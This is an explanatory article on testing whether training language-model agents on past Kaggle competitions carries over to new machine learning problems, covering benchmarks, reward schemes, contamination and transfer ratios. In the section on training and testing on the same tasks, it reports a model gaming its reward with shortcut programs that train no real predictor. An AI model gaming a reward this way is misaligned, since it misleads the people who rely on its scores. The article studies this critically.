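# Does training on Kaggle-style machine learning tasks carry over to new problems? How it is tested and what the tests show

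## Kaggle-style training and what counts as a new problem

Machine learning engineering is the work of turning a dataset and a goal into a working predictive model. The engineer prepares the data, chooses a method, trains a model, checks it on data kept aside, and tries again. Language models now do much of this work as agents. An agent works in steps inside a program called a scaffold, which prompts the model, runs the code it writes and returns the output. Developers have begun to train models specifically for this work through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. They take most of the practice tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

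*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on Kaggle-style tasks. The model reached medal level in 37.9% of a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions before training and 72.7% after. None of the 22 was among the training tasks, but many of those tasks were also past Kaggle competitions, with a similar layout and similar scoring. The model may therefore have become better at machine learning engineering in general, or just at old Kaggle competitions. Finding out which requires testing it on problems that are new to it, and a problem can be new in more than one way.

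### From competition to graded task

Kaggle has run competitions since 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017. A host publishes a problem description, training data with the right answers (the labels), test data without them, and a metric, the formula for scoring predictions. Competitors submit predictions for the test data. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) includes a short worked example, a competition to predict whether online comments break a community's rules. Some rules in the test data never occur in the training data, so the sample solution leaves out one rule at a time, trains on the rest and measures performance on the missing rule. It then retrains on everything and writes the submission file.

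Each submission is scored on two different test sets. Kaggle shows one score immediately on a public leaderboard, but hides the other, which determines the final ranking, until the deadline because people tune for a score they can see. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, describe an example from the M5 competition, where teams forecast daily Walmart sales. Many top teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05 because it improved their public scores. Sales in June 2016 then didn't rise as they had in earlier years. Some of the public top 100 fell sharply in the final ranking, and teams that hadn't used a multiplier climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. M5 was an extreme case, since the two scores differ by about 5–10% of the range of public scores in most competitions.

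Medals depend on the final rank and on the size of the field. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, give Kaggle's thresholds:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places + 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places + 0.2% of teams |

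Once a competition has ended, a researcher can turn it into a task that a computer grades automatically. Chan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this by hand. For each competition, they saved the description, the data and a snapshot of the private leaderboard, and rewrote the metric as a local grading program. Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret after the deadline, so in most cases they made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. An agent gets the description and the data, works for up to 24 hours, and produces a file of predictions. The grader scores the file and looks up where that score would have ranked among the human teams.

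That placing is approximate because the agent is scored on a different test set from the humans and often has better tools. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions scored about the same on the old and new test sets, which addresses the difference in test sets but not the difference in tools.

### MLE-bench, its Lite subset and MLE-Dojo

The resulting benchmark, MLE-bench, has 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed ones, dropped the less carefully vetted community contests, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rated 22 of the 75 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They rated another 38 as medium and 15 as high. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned any medal. In October 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's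 o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, reached 16.9%. By February 2026 the top score on the public leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* repository was 61.3%, excluding entries marked for known leakage.

One pass through all 75 tasks takes 1,800 hours of GPU time, so many groups run only the 22 low-complexity tasks, known as MLE-bench Lite. Lite needs 158 GB of data, compared with 3.3 TB for the full set. The sample is narrow, with eight image classification tasks, four text classification tasks and four tabular tasks (predictions from rows and columns). It is also small, so each task is worth 4.5 percentage points. OpenAI lists known faults in several of the tasks. In one about requests for free pizza, a data field reveals the answer. In three others, the top human score is barely better than the median.

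Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *MLE-Dojo*, a larger set of competitions, for training as well as testing. They combined 68 competitions from MLE-bench, 74 from an earlier collection called DSBench and 75 that they prepared themselves. After removing duplicates they had just over 200, and they assigned 150 to training and 50 to evaluation. MLE-Dojo also gives the agent more feedback, because it returns a score for each submission, whereas MLE-bench's tool checks only whether a submission file is valid.

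For that score Qiang and colleagues wanted something finer than medals, which treat 101st place and 900th place in a field of 1,000 alike. Their HumanRank score is

s = 1 − p/N,

where p is the rank the submission would have had and N is the number of submissions on the leaderboard. Suppose an agent's predictions would have come 150th out of 1,000. Its HumanRank score is 1 − 150/1,000 = 0.85, so it did better than 85% of the field. It would still have won nothing, because bronze in a field of that size stops at 100th place, a score of 0.90. Qiang and colleagues compute the score on the public and private leaderboards separately and take the average.

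Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) report the same quantity as a percentage in *AgentGA*. They note that when many teams have similar scores, a tiny change in score can move the rank a long way.

### How a score becomes training

Reinforcement learning on such tasks repeats a short cycle:

1. Attempt. The model reads the task and writes code, or revises code from an earlier try.
2. Run. The scaffold executes the code, which trains a predictive model and writes a submission file.
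3. Score. The grader compares the file with the hidden labels and turns the result into a reward.
4. Update. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices behind high rewards become more likely and those behind low rewards less likely.

An attempt's reward is often judged relative to the rewards of other attempts. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws several attempts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts get rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.5. The update then makes the model much more likely to produce the last attempt, slightly more likely to produce the third, and less likely to produce the first, while the second contributes nothing. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so tasks that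 are far too easy or far too hard waste computing time. In *AceGRPO*, an invalid file gets a reward of zero, and a valid one gets a mixture of the HumanRank score and the improvement over the previous version.

Du and colleagues use the reward directly, without comparing attempts within a group, and they tie it to medals:

| Result of an experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's actions caused an error | −1.0 |
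| No error, but no file the grader could score | −0.6 |
| Valid submission below the medal line | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver medal | 1.0 |
| Gold medal | 2.0 |

A valid submission also gains 0.2 if it is better than the previous one, or loses 0.2 if it is worse. Crossing the medal threshold adds by far the most, 1.4 points, and the medal rate is also what MLE-bench reports. The training therefore rewards the benchmark's own measure of success, even though it uses none of the benchmark's tasks. This doesn't prove there is a problem, since a model that wins a medal is usually a better model. But anything that gets a solution over the medal threshold earns the same reward, whether or not it would be useful elsewhere.

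Reinforcement learning was also only the last stage of training. Du and colleagues first trained the model on general coding and tool use, then on recorded solutions from a teacher model (supervised fine-tuning). The rise from 37.9% to 72.7% includes the effects of all these stages.

The same pool of competitions can be used for training and testing because both need a task, hidden labels and a program that computes a score. An evaluator reports the score, while a trainer uses it to update the model. Sharing a pool makes it easy to mix training and test tasks. A model trained on every task in MLE-Dojo would have trained on 68 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench. Careful developers remove the overlap. For example, *Sage-A1.5* (2026) converted old Kaggle competitions into training tasks and also drew on MLE-Dojo, but left out any task in the full MLE-bench set.

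### Three ways to a higher score

A model can do better on a competition because it remembers a particular solution. Winners often publish their methods, including the model architecture and data tricks, and a model that has read about these methods can reuse them. That helps little on a problem with no public solution. Models can also remember the data itself. Chan and colleagues found that the base model of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset when given the first few. They forbid agents to write in answers from memory and compare submitted code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition, but they concede that the reuse of a high-level strategy is hard to detect.

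It can also learn the habits of the format. Chan and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-4o, in three scaffolds, so its knowledge of machine learning was the same in each. It won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, which is purpose-built for Kaggle, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. The share of valid submissions differed much less. In the general-purpose scaffolds the agent tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting for improvements until it reached the 24-hour limit or a cap on the number of attempts.

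Training can build the same persistence into the model, along with routines such as saving a submission early, checking that it is valid and keeping the best candidate so far. Models can improve a lot on validity alone. Even in AIDE, only 54.9% of GPT-4o's attempts produced a valid submission, whereas the model that Cai and colleagues trained reached 100% on MLE-bench Lite. These routines should carry over to any new competition with the same format, but they are much less useful when a task has no submission file and no chosen metric.

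The model may instead have learned to do machine learning better. In the competition about community rules, for example, this means noticing that the test data contain unfamiliar rules, seeing that an ordinary random split would greatly overestimate performance, and holding out whole rules instead. A model that can reason this way will also do so on a hospital's records or a laboratory's sensor data, where nobody has written up a solution.

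Format habits and skill overlap. For example, cross-validation, which means training and testing on several different splits of the data, is both a Kaggle routine and good practice in general. One can rarely tell from a single score which of the three explanations accounts for an improvement. A test can rule out one of them and measure how much of the improvement remains.

### Held out does not mean fresh

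A held-out task is one that the training under study did not use. A task is fresh if its data, discussion and solutions were not public when the model's training data ended. Every fresh task is held out, but most held-out Kaggle tasks are not fresh, because language models are pretrained on much of the internet long before any competition training. Bönisch and Losaria counted about 5.9 million public Kaggle notebooks as of June 2025 and collected 4,419 solution write-ups, most of them from top-ranking teams. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have trained on all of the public Kaggle material, including their test sets. They grade two of the Lite tasks, on insults and toxic comments, against labels that Kaggle itself released. Their checks found no sign that memorization inflated GPT-4o's scores, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model that had not gone through competition training.

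Making a new test set from old data does not make a task new either. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a training pool in which data from ended competitions is split again into training and test sets, partly to avoid overfitting to any fixed benchmark. This changes which rows are hidden, but the competition and its write-ups are as old as before.

Removing overlaps by name can also miss closely related competitions. MLE-bench contains the plant-identification contests Herbarium 2020, 2021 and 2022, and Lite contains two text normalization contests, one for English and one for Russian. A training pool can exclude every competition in MLE-bench and still include another edition from the same series, with similar data and a similar winning method.

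Finally, the cutoff has to cover every stage of training. When a model is trained on a teacher model's recorded solutions, information from the teacher's training data can reach the student, so a competition that ended after the student's original training cutoff but before the teacher's can't be assumed to be new to the student.

### Six test designs, from near to far

Researchers have several ways to make test tasks differ from training tasks. Each successive row of the table removes something that the model could otherwise rely on.

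| Test tasks | What is new | What could still explain an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The training tasks themselves | Nothing | Remembered solutions, format habits, skill |
| Other past competitions | The particular problem | Solutions read earlier, sibling competitions, format habits, skill |
| Other task families | The data type, the kind of output or the whole format | Solutions read earlier if the tasks are old, general agent habits, skill |
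| Competitions launched after the training cutoff | No solution existed to read | Format habits, resemblance to older competitions, skill |
| Entries in live competitions | Nobody outside the host knows the private test labels yet | Format habits, notebooks that rivals share during the contest, skill |
| Unpublished research problems | No public counterpart, and often no ready-made metric | General agent habits, skill |

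The order is only rough, because a competition from last month may be another tabular problem with a standard solution, and a task of an unfamiliar type may be ten years old and thoroughly discussed. There is also less evidence towards the bottom of the table. Anyone can rerun hundreds of past competitions overnight, but a live competition runs once, on a fixed schedule, and outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's internal problems. A poor result on a task far from the training tasks is also hard to interpret, since a human Kaggle champion might struggle with a vague research question too.

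### Gain and transfer ratio

These designs can be compared by their gain, a measure meant not to depend on how hard the tasks are. The gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's score on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and time limit. The starting model is the same model just before the competition-style training. MLExpert's gain on MLE-bench Lite is 72.7 − 37.9 = 34.8 percentage points. This figure is somewhat generous because the baseline model had not yet gone through the general coding stage either.

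The transfer ratio is the gain on fresh or held-out tasks divided by the gain on the training tasks or the target benchmark. A ratio of 1 means the whole improvement carried over, and 0 means none of it did.

In an invented example, a starting model wins medals in 40% of benchmark competitions, and after training it wins them in 70%, a gain of 30 points. On fresh competitions, the starting model wins medals in 25% and the trained model in 40%, a gain of 15 points. The transfer ratio is 15/30 = 0.5, so half of the improvement carried over. Looking only at the trained model would be misleading, because its fall from 70% to 40%, the starting model's original score, could suggest that the training taught nothing of general use. The starting model's score also fell, by 15 points, without any competition training, perhaps because the fresh competitions were harder or because both models had already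 read about the old ones.

The ratio becomes erratic when the gain on the benchmark is small, and with only a handful of fresh tasks, chance alone can change it a lot. It can also be low because the starting model already scored near the maximum on the fresh tasks and had little room to improve. What the ratio means also depends on the tasks. A ratio of 1 on fresh Kaggle competitions would make it unlikely that the gain came from remembered solutions, but a model that had learned only habits specific to the Kaggle format could also score 1.

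## Training on some past competitions and testing on others

The easiest way to test transfer is to train a model on some past competitions and score it on the rest. In the three studies with the fullest results for this design, the trained model did clearly better than the untrained one on the competitions left out of training. Only one of the three also reports scores on its training tasks. In that study, about 84% of the gain carried over to the ten test tasks, but two of them account for most of that figure.

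### Training and testing on the same tasks

Some studies train and test on the same competitions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions for one to three days, until its reward stopped rising. They then drew 128 solutions from each copy and reported the best one. These results were on average 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, running in the AIDE scaffold.

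Training a separate copy of a small model on each competition shows whether that works better than prompting a large model for a single task. It can't show transfer, because no copy was tested on a competition other than the one it was trained on. In the first version of the paper, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) listed generalization to new tasks as future work. The version published at ICLR 2026 uses the same 12 tasks, adds no test on unseen ones, and limits its claim to results "for a given MLE task".

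Even as a measure of skill on those 12 tasks, the scores are generous. The grader that supplied the reward during training also produced the final results, so the hidden labels guided both the training and the choice of the best solution. AIDE has to choose its final solution without seeing test scores. The number of draws matters too. On the competition about requests for free pizza, the best of 128 solutions scored 0.663, while the best of eight scored 0.621, just below Claude's 0.627. (In fairness, AIDE also tried a few hundred solutions per task on the four tasks where Yang and colleagues counted them.)

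Training on one task can also reward tricks that are useless on other tasks. One of the 12 competitions asks for the words in a tweet that carry its sentiment, and scores answers by their overlap with the correct words. In an early experiment, the model settled on a program that picked whichever word overlapped most with the tweet itself, without training a predictive model. On the pizza task, another copy of the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods reached 0.65. Both results would count as progress in a test on the training task itself. Yang and colleagues changed the training to discourage such shortcuts, by giving partial credit for steps such as loading the data and by giving more weight to slow programs.

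Weak tests of transfer are also common outside machine learning engineering. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most studies that train agents with reinforcement learning test them mainly on tasks similar to the training tasks.

### Nine training tasks and ten new ones

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, split their tasks and published a score for each one. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on nine tasks, which included image, text, tabular and graph data, then tested it on three of the nine and on ten other competitions from MLE-bench. They chose fairly simple tasks for training, because these run quickly, and harder ones for testing.

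The training had two stages. First, GPT-4o-mini worked on the nine tasks until it had produced 10,000 recorded attempts, and the 7B model learned to imitate them. Liu and colleagues wanted these attempts to be varied, so each one began with one to three suggestions from a pool of ideas about the data, the model or the training procedure. Second came reinforcement learning, one step at a time. A full attempt can take half an hour, which makes it slow to reward whole attempts. Instead, the training program picked a point midway through a recorded attempt, asked the model for the next action, ran that action and scored the result. The reward was:

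- −1 for an invalid action or an error;
- 0 for a valid action that left the code unchanged, or for a failure such as running out of memory;
- (new score − old score) / (best human score − initial score) for an edit that ran successfully.

If the initial script is 60% accurate and the best human solution is 90% accurate, an edit that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% earns 6/30 = 0.2. Dividing by the gap between the initial score and the best human score puts tasks with different metrics on a similar scale.

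In this set-up, the 7B model chooses and describes each change, and a second model, which had 32 billion parameters during data collection, edits the code. Any skill that carries over to new tasks is therefore mostly judgment about what to try next, along with the ability to issue valid actions.

At test time, the agent again starts from a working script and tries to improve it. Liu and colleagues report the percentage improvement over that script, averaged over eight attempts. For the trained model, this was 18.01% on the three held-in tasks and 15.91% on the ten held-out tasks.

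These two figures look almost equal, but a transfer ratio also needs the starting model's scores. The closest match in the results is the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same scaffold, called MLAB. Averaging its per-task scores gives this comparison:

| | Three held-in tasks | Ten held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.00% | 1.56% |
| Trained model | 18.01% | 15.91% |
| Gain (percentage points) | 17.02 | 14.36 |

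The transfer ratio is 14.36/17.02 = 0.84. Taken at face value, this ratio means that about five-sixths of what the model learned on its practice tasks was useful on competitions it hadn't practised on.

### Two tasks supply most of the average

The scores for the individual tasks make that figure much less secure:

| Held-out task | Untrained | Trained | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying individual whales in photographs | 12.25% | 72.89% | 60.64 |
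| Cleaning up scanned documents | 2.10% | 52.38% | 50.28 |
| Classifying leaves | 2.52% | 13.87% | 11.35 |
| Matching phrases from patents | 3.75% | 12.96% | 9.21 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | −6.32% | 1.41% | 7.73 |
| Identifying the authors of horror stories | −0.46% | 1.76% | 2.22 |
| Detecting insults | 0.51% | 1.74% | 1.23 |
| Scoring essays | 1.23% | 1.91% | 0.68 |
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.16 |
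| Detecting toxic comments | −0.06% | 0.01% | 0.07 |

Two of the ten tasks, one involving whales and the other scanned documents, account for 79% of the trained model's total improvement. The median improvement is only 1.8%. Without those two tasks, the average gain on held-out tasks falls to 4.1 points and the transfer ratio falls to 0.24.

CIFAR-10, a standard image classification task, supplies 63% of the held-in total, so that side is just as lopsided. Leaving it out while keeping all ten held-out tasks raises the ratio to 1.54. Dropping one or two tasks can therefore move the ratio anywhere from 0.24 to 1.54.

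Percentage improvement is part of the trouble because it depends heavily on how good the initial script was. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as a 50% improvement, while raising one from 0.97 to 0.98 counts as 1%, even if the second is harder. Some of the ten tasks left almost no room for improvement. No agent in the comparison, which included GPT-5 in three different scaffolds, improved the script by more than 0.35% on toxic comments or 0.25% on the Tabular Playground task. The low median therefore understates what the model learned, while the two large results inflate the average.

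The training very probably helped on new competitions, although the figure of 0.84 isn't a good estimate of how much. The trained model beat the untrained one on all ten held-out tasks. If training had made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. Some of the individual results are shaky (the improvement on leaves was 14%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across attempts), but they are unlikely to all err in the same direction.

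Similarity between tasks doesn't obviously explain the pattern either. One held-in task and the held-out essay task in the table both involve scoring student essays, but the trained model improved the held-in script by 13.5% and the held-out one by only 1.9%. A larger improvement on the held-out task was possible, since Gemini 2.5 Pro in AIDE reached 7.4%.

### Practice that makes other tasks worse

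Liu and colleagues also changed parts of the training one at a time. The table compares these versions with the same untrained model as before. The figures in the last row are rounded.

| Training | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.0% | 15.9% | 0.84 |
| Rewarding whole attempts instead of single steps | 10.7% | 2.9% | 0.13 |
| Without the reward scale described above | 9.8% | −1.7% | −0.37 |
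| Reinforcement learning directly from the instruct model | 13% | −12% | about −1.1 |

All four versions improved on the tasks they had practised, some more than others. On new tasks, the results ranged from a large improvement to a clear decline in the last row, where the model made the scripts worse. The held-in column alone therefore doesn't show whether a method helps on new tasks.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the imitation stage, which taught the model to produce valid actions and try a wide range of them. Without it, reinforcement learning had fewer kinds of action to choose from and could reinforce the few that worked on the nine training tasks but didn't suit the others. That explanation is plausible, though these averages need the same caution as before. For example, the improvement on whales was 73% with the full reward but only 3% to 28% when they removed one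 part of it. Still, a fall from +16% to −12% over ten tasks is hard to attribute to a single task. Of the three studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that training on machine learning tasks can teach a model to do well on those tasks but badly on others.

Reinforcement learning on more tasks also seems to help, though the evidence for a trend is thin. The average improvement on held-out tasks was close to 0% with no reinforcement learning, about 3% with reinforcement learning on three tasks, about 6% with six and about 16% with nine. More tasks plausibly make it harder to succeed with tricks that suit only one or two of them. But these results are only four points on a graph, and the imitation stage used all nine tasks in every case. The rise between six and nine tasks amounts to about 100 percentage points when added up across the ten held-out tasks. In the final model, the eight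 tasks with the smallest improvements contribute only 34 points in total, so most of the rise probably came from the other two, whales and scanned documents.

*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used few training tasks. It divided the work between one model that suggests ideas and another that carries them out, and trained only the first. Training on about 1,000 samples from 10 tasks improved that model's results by 11.5% relative to the untrained version. This suggests that a handful of tasks is enough to change what a model proposes, but it is evidence of transfer only to the extent that the test tasks differed from those ten.

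### Larger pools, with overlapping competitions removed

The two larger studies train on more than a hundred competitions and test on MLE-bench Lite. Because that benchmark is public, the training pool has to exclude its competitions.

Cai and colleagues started from MLE-Dojo, removed the 68 competitions that also appear in MLE-bench, and trained on the remaining 134. Du and colleagues also took 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo after removing overlaps, and added 154 that they converted from other old competitions. To find these, an automated program searched a list of 11,649 competitions for finished contests with at least 50 teams, skipping those on a list of existing tasks. People then reviewed the 160 resulting tasks and rejected six for faulty labels or scoring.

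Like *Sage-A1.5*, both papers exclude all 75 MLE-bench competitions from training, which is stricter than a test on the 22 in Lite requires. Some of the other 53 closely resemble competitions in Lite, so this rule removes those too. It doesn't remove similar competitions outside MLE-bench, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Du and colleagues describe a check for them. A pool of 288 old competitions may well contain a few.

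A different approach, in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), is to train on small artificial tasks.

On Lite, both of the large pools produced big gains. The model of Cai and colleagues, Ace-30B, began as Qwen3-30B, and MLExpert began as Qwen3.6-35B. Each group ran all 22 tasks three times, with up to 12 hours per task:

| Share of attempts | Ace-30B before | Ace-30B after | MLExpert before | MLExpert after |
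|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 27.3% | 51.5% | 37.9% | 72.7% |
| Gold | 18.2% | 31.8% | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| Silver | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Bronze | 1.5% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Better than the median human team | 50.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 84.8% |

Neither group reports the medal rate on its training competitions, so readers cannot calculate a transfer ratio for either model. A gain of 24 points on Lite would mean that less than half of the improvement carried over if the medal rate rose by 60 points on the training competitions, but almost all of it if the rate rose by 25 points.

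One result does count against the idea that Ace-30B mainly learned its own training tasks. Its medal rate on Lite rose from 37.3% after 200 training steps to 51.5% at the end of the full run, whereas scores on other tasks usually level off or fall when a model fits its training tasks too closely.

Over 66 attempts, MLExpert's medals rose from 25 to 48, with 18 more golds and one fewer bronze. This suggests the model did not learn merely to clear the bronze line, which its reward could have taught it to do by jumping 1.4 points there. Ace-30B gained nine golds and seven bronzes, so a larger share of its new medals were bronze, even though medals played no part in its reward.

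### How much of the gain comes from valid files

A model can raise its medal rate in two ways: by producing a valid submission more often, or by winning more medals with the submissions that are valid. In symbols,

medal rate = v × q,

where v is the valid-submission rate and q is the share of valid attempts that win a medal. The first factor is largely a matter of format, so a model can raise v without becoming any better at prediction.

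Cai and colleagues report both rates for Ace-30B, so it is possible to separate the two effects. Three runs of 22 tasks make 66 attempts:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 56 of 66 (84.85%) | 66 of 66 (100%) |
| Medals | 18 of 66 (27.27%) | 34 of 66 (51.52%) |
| Medals per valid submission | 32.1% | 51.5% |

Training produced ten more valid submissions and 16 more medals. Before training, 32.1% of valid submissions won medals. At that rate, the ten new ones would have won 3.2 medals, raising the medal rate by 4.9 percentage points. The medal rate rose by 24.2 points, so the additional valid submissions explain about 5 points of the gain, and better solutions explain the other 19.

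This calculation assumes that the newly valid attempts were no harder than the rest. They may have been harder, since the untrained model had failed on them, and in that case validity accounts for less than 5 points. At the other extreme, all ten could have won medals. Validity would then account for 15 points, and the remaining 9 would still reflect better solutions.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps without the part of the reward given for improving on the previous version. Its valid-submission rate on Lite rose from 84.8% to 92.4%, but its medal rate fell from 27.3% to 19.7%. The drop is only about five medals in 66 attempts, so it may be partly chance. Still, the extra valid submissions brought no extra medals, and a study that reported only valid submissions would have made the training look successful.

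The higher quality of Ace-30B's solutions could itself have a simple cause, which is persistence. A model that keeps working for all 12 hours has more chances to find something good than one that stops trying new ideas. Cai and colleagues did find that the untrained model mostly stopped improving after about six hours, while Ace-30B continued. But they also scored the first valid submission of each attempt, before persistence could make much difference:

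| Medals per valid attempt | Untrained model | Ace-30B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valid submission | 10.7% | 27.3% | 16.6 points |
| Final submission | 32.1% | 51.5% | 19.4 points |

Most of the difference was already present in the first working solution. Ace-30B also reached its first working solution sooner, after 3.7 steps on average, compared with 18.5 for the other model. So it had mainly learned to write a better first solution, and both models improved by similar amounts over the rest of the 12 hours.

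Du and colleagues don't report valid submissions for MLExpert, so the same analysis isn't possible there. Its gold medals rose so much that valid files are unlikely to account for most of the gain, unless the starting model had been failing mainly on tasks where gold was easy to win.

### Which stage of training helped

Du and colleagues tested MLExpert after each stage of its training:

| Stage | Medal rate on Lite | Change (points) |
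|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% | |
| After imitating general coding and tool use | 47.0% | +9.1 |
| After imitating solutions to machine learning tasks | 62.1% | +15.2 |
| After reinforcement learning on such tasks | 72.7% | +10.6 |

The first stage contained no competition training but supplied about a quarter of the total 34.8-point gain. The effect of competition-style training should therefore be measured from the model that scored 47.0% after that stage, which gives a gain of 25.8 points. That gain isn't purely from Kaggle-style tasks, because the second stage also included experiments based on scientific papers, which made up 224 of its 636 recorded attempts.

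More than half of the 25.8 points came from imitation. The teacher for the competition tasks was GLM-5.2, a large model released in June 2026, and Du and colleagues dropped only the attempts whose best submission fell in roughly the bottom 40% of the leaderboard. Some of what MLExpert gained at this stage may be methods that were in GLM-5.2's training data but not in the smaller model's. Reinforcement learning provides no such outside source of methods, so the model has to find better solutions using what it has already learned and the results of its own experiments.

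Reinforcement learning didn't always help, though. Du and colleagues tried two standard methods on the same starting model, which scored 62.1%. GRPO ended at 56.1%, and a method similar to PPO ended at 60.6%. Both scores are slightly below the starting score, but the differences are within the variation between runs. The team's own method, which rewards the model after each experiment instead of after a whole attempt, reached 72.7%.

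Cai and colleagues similarly found that ordinary GRPO raised the medal rate from 27.3% to only 34.9%, slightly less than the 36.4% they got by training the model to imitate successful solutions. Their full method, which differs mainly in choosing which unfinished solutions to practise on, reached 51.5%. This is the third study, counting that of Liu and colleagues, in which the same practice tasks led to very different scores on other competitions. How well competition training transfers seems to depend at least as much on the training method as on the tasks.

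It also means that the published gains somewhat overstate what competition training generally achieves. Each study's headline figure comes from the version that did best on the held-out tasks. If the researchers also used those tasks to choose between versions, the tasks were not fully held out, even though the model never trained on them.

### What a remembered solution could still explain

These results show that the models learned more than the answers to their practice tasks. At least for Ace-30B, they also show that submitting valid files can't explain the whole gain. They don't show how much of the improvement depends on solutions the models had read, because every test competition had ended, and its discussion was public, before the training.

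Subtracting the starting model's score removes some of this problem. Both versions of the model had read the same web pages, so any benefit the starting model already got from them cancels out. But training can change how much a model uses what it has read. Suppose a model has read which neural network won an old image competition. Before training, it writes a quick, ordinary solution anyway, because it hasn't been trained to do more. Then it is trained on 134 old competitions. In many of them, it remembers a winning method and can earn a high reward by using it, so it could learn to begin each competition by recalling what won.

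That habit would carry over very well to Lite, where the winning methods are also public, but it would be far less useful in a competition that opened last week. It would also produce much the same pattern as Ace-30B's results, with better solutions, and not just more valid files, from the first working submission onward. So would learning to choose good methods independently, and we can't tell the two apart from scores on old competitions.

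One example from Du and colleagues is weak evidence of real skill. In a 2013 competition to recognize birds from sound recordings, MLExpert began with simple audio features and a standard tree-based method, then switched to a pretrained audio network, and later fine-tuned a newer one. Its score rose from 0.58 to 0.964 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The version without reinforcement learning started at 0.60 but reached only 0.88. In this case, unlike in Ace-30B's results, the benefit came from later experiments rather than a better first attempt.

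Both audio networks appeared years after 2013, so MLExpert can't have copied them from the original winners. It may still have got them from discussions of later bird-sound competitions, which Kaggle has hosted regularly. This is also a single case, which Du and colleagues picked as an illustration.

A study of this kind could test the memory explanation more directly by comparing gains on widely discussed competitions with gains on obscure ones. If training mainly taught recall, the gains should be much larger on the widely discussed ones. None of the three studies reports this comparison. Lite has only 22 tasks, so splitting them this way would leave two groups so small that chance could easily hide a difference.

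## Testing on other kinds of task and in other scaffolds

A held-out test gives stronger evidence of carry-over when its competitions differ more from the training ones. Researchers can widen this difference by keeping a whole kind of task out of training, or by running the trained model in a scaffold it never trained in. Studies that widen this difference find modest gains. In several cases, the trained model improved mainly by submitting valid files more often.

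### Competitions come in families

Kaggle hosts run new editions of old contests, reuse datasets and set several problems on one theme, so a random split tends to put similar tasks in both the training and test sets. Of the roughly 200 competitions that Qiang and colleagues list for MLE-Dojo, 45 belong to Kaggle's two Playground series, which are practice contests on tabular data. A random draw of 50 test tasks would include about 11 of these 45 and leave the other 34 for training.

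Small families have the same problem. If a test competition has one sibling in the pool of 200, the chance that the sibling is among the 150 training tasks is 150/199, or about 75%. For a competition with three siblings, such as any of the four weekly rounds of forecasting COVID-19 cases, the chance that at least one is in training is about 99%.

Qiang and colleagues didn't draw their 50 evaluation tasks at random. They favoured tasks from earlier benchmarks and added others for variety, but relatives still ended up on both sides:

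| Evaluation task | Relatives left for training |
|---|---|
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 and May 2022 | 43 other Playground contests |
| Plant Pathology 2020 | Plant Pathology 2021 |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments | Jigsaw, unintended bias in toxicity |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | LLM Classification Finetuning |

The last pair has the same metric, tags and size to the hundredth of a megabyte, so it is almost certainly one dataset under two names, and a program that compares names would keep both.

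This matters for Ace-30B, which Cai and colleagues trained on the 134 MLE-Dojo competitions outside MLE-bench. Excluding MLE-bench removed the two Playground contests in Lite but left the other 43, which make up nearly a third of the training pool. Their effect on the Lite score is probably small, because only two of the 22 Lite tasks are Playground contests. One of those two, from December 2021, also leaves little room for improvement, since the eight models that Qiang and colleagues tested averaged a perfect HumanRank score on it.

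### Leaving out a whole family

A stronger design starts from a property of the tasks instead of a list of names. To find out whether practice on other data helps with images, for example, a researcher would:

1. set aside some image competitions for testing;
2. train one model on a pool with no image competitions at all;
3. train a second model on a pool of the same size that does include image competitions, though not the test ones;
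4. run both models, and the starting model, on the test competitions.

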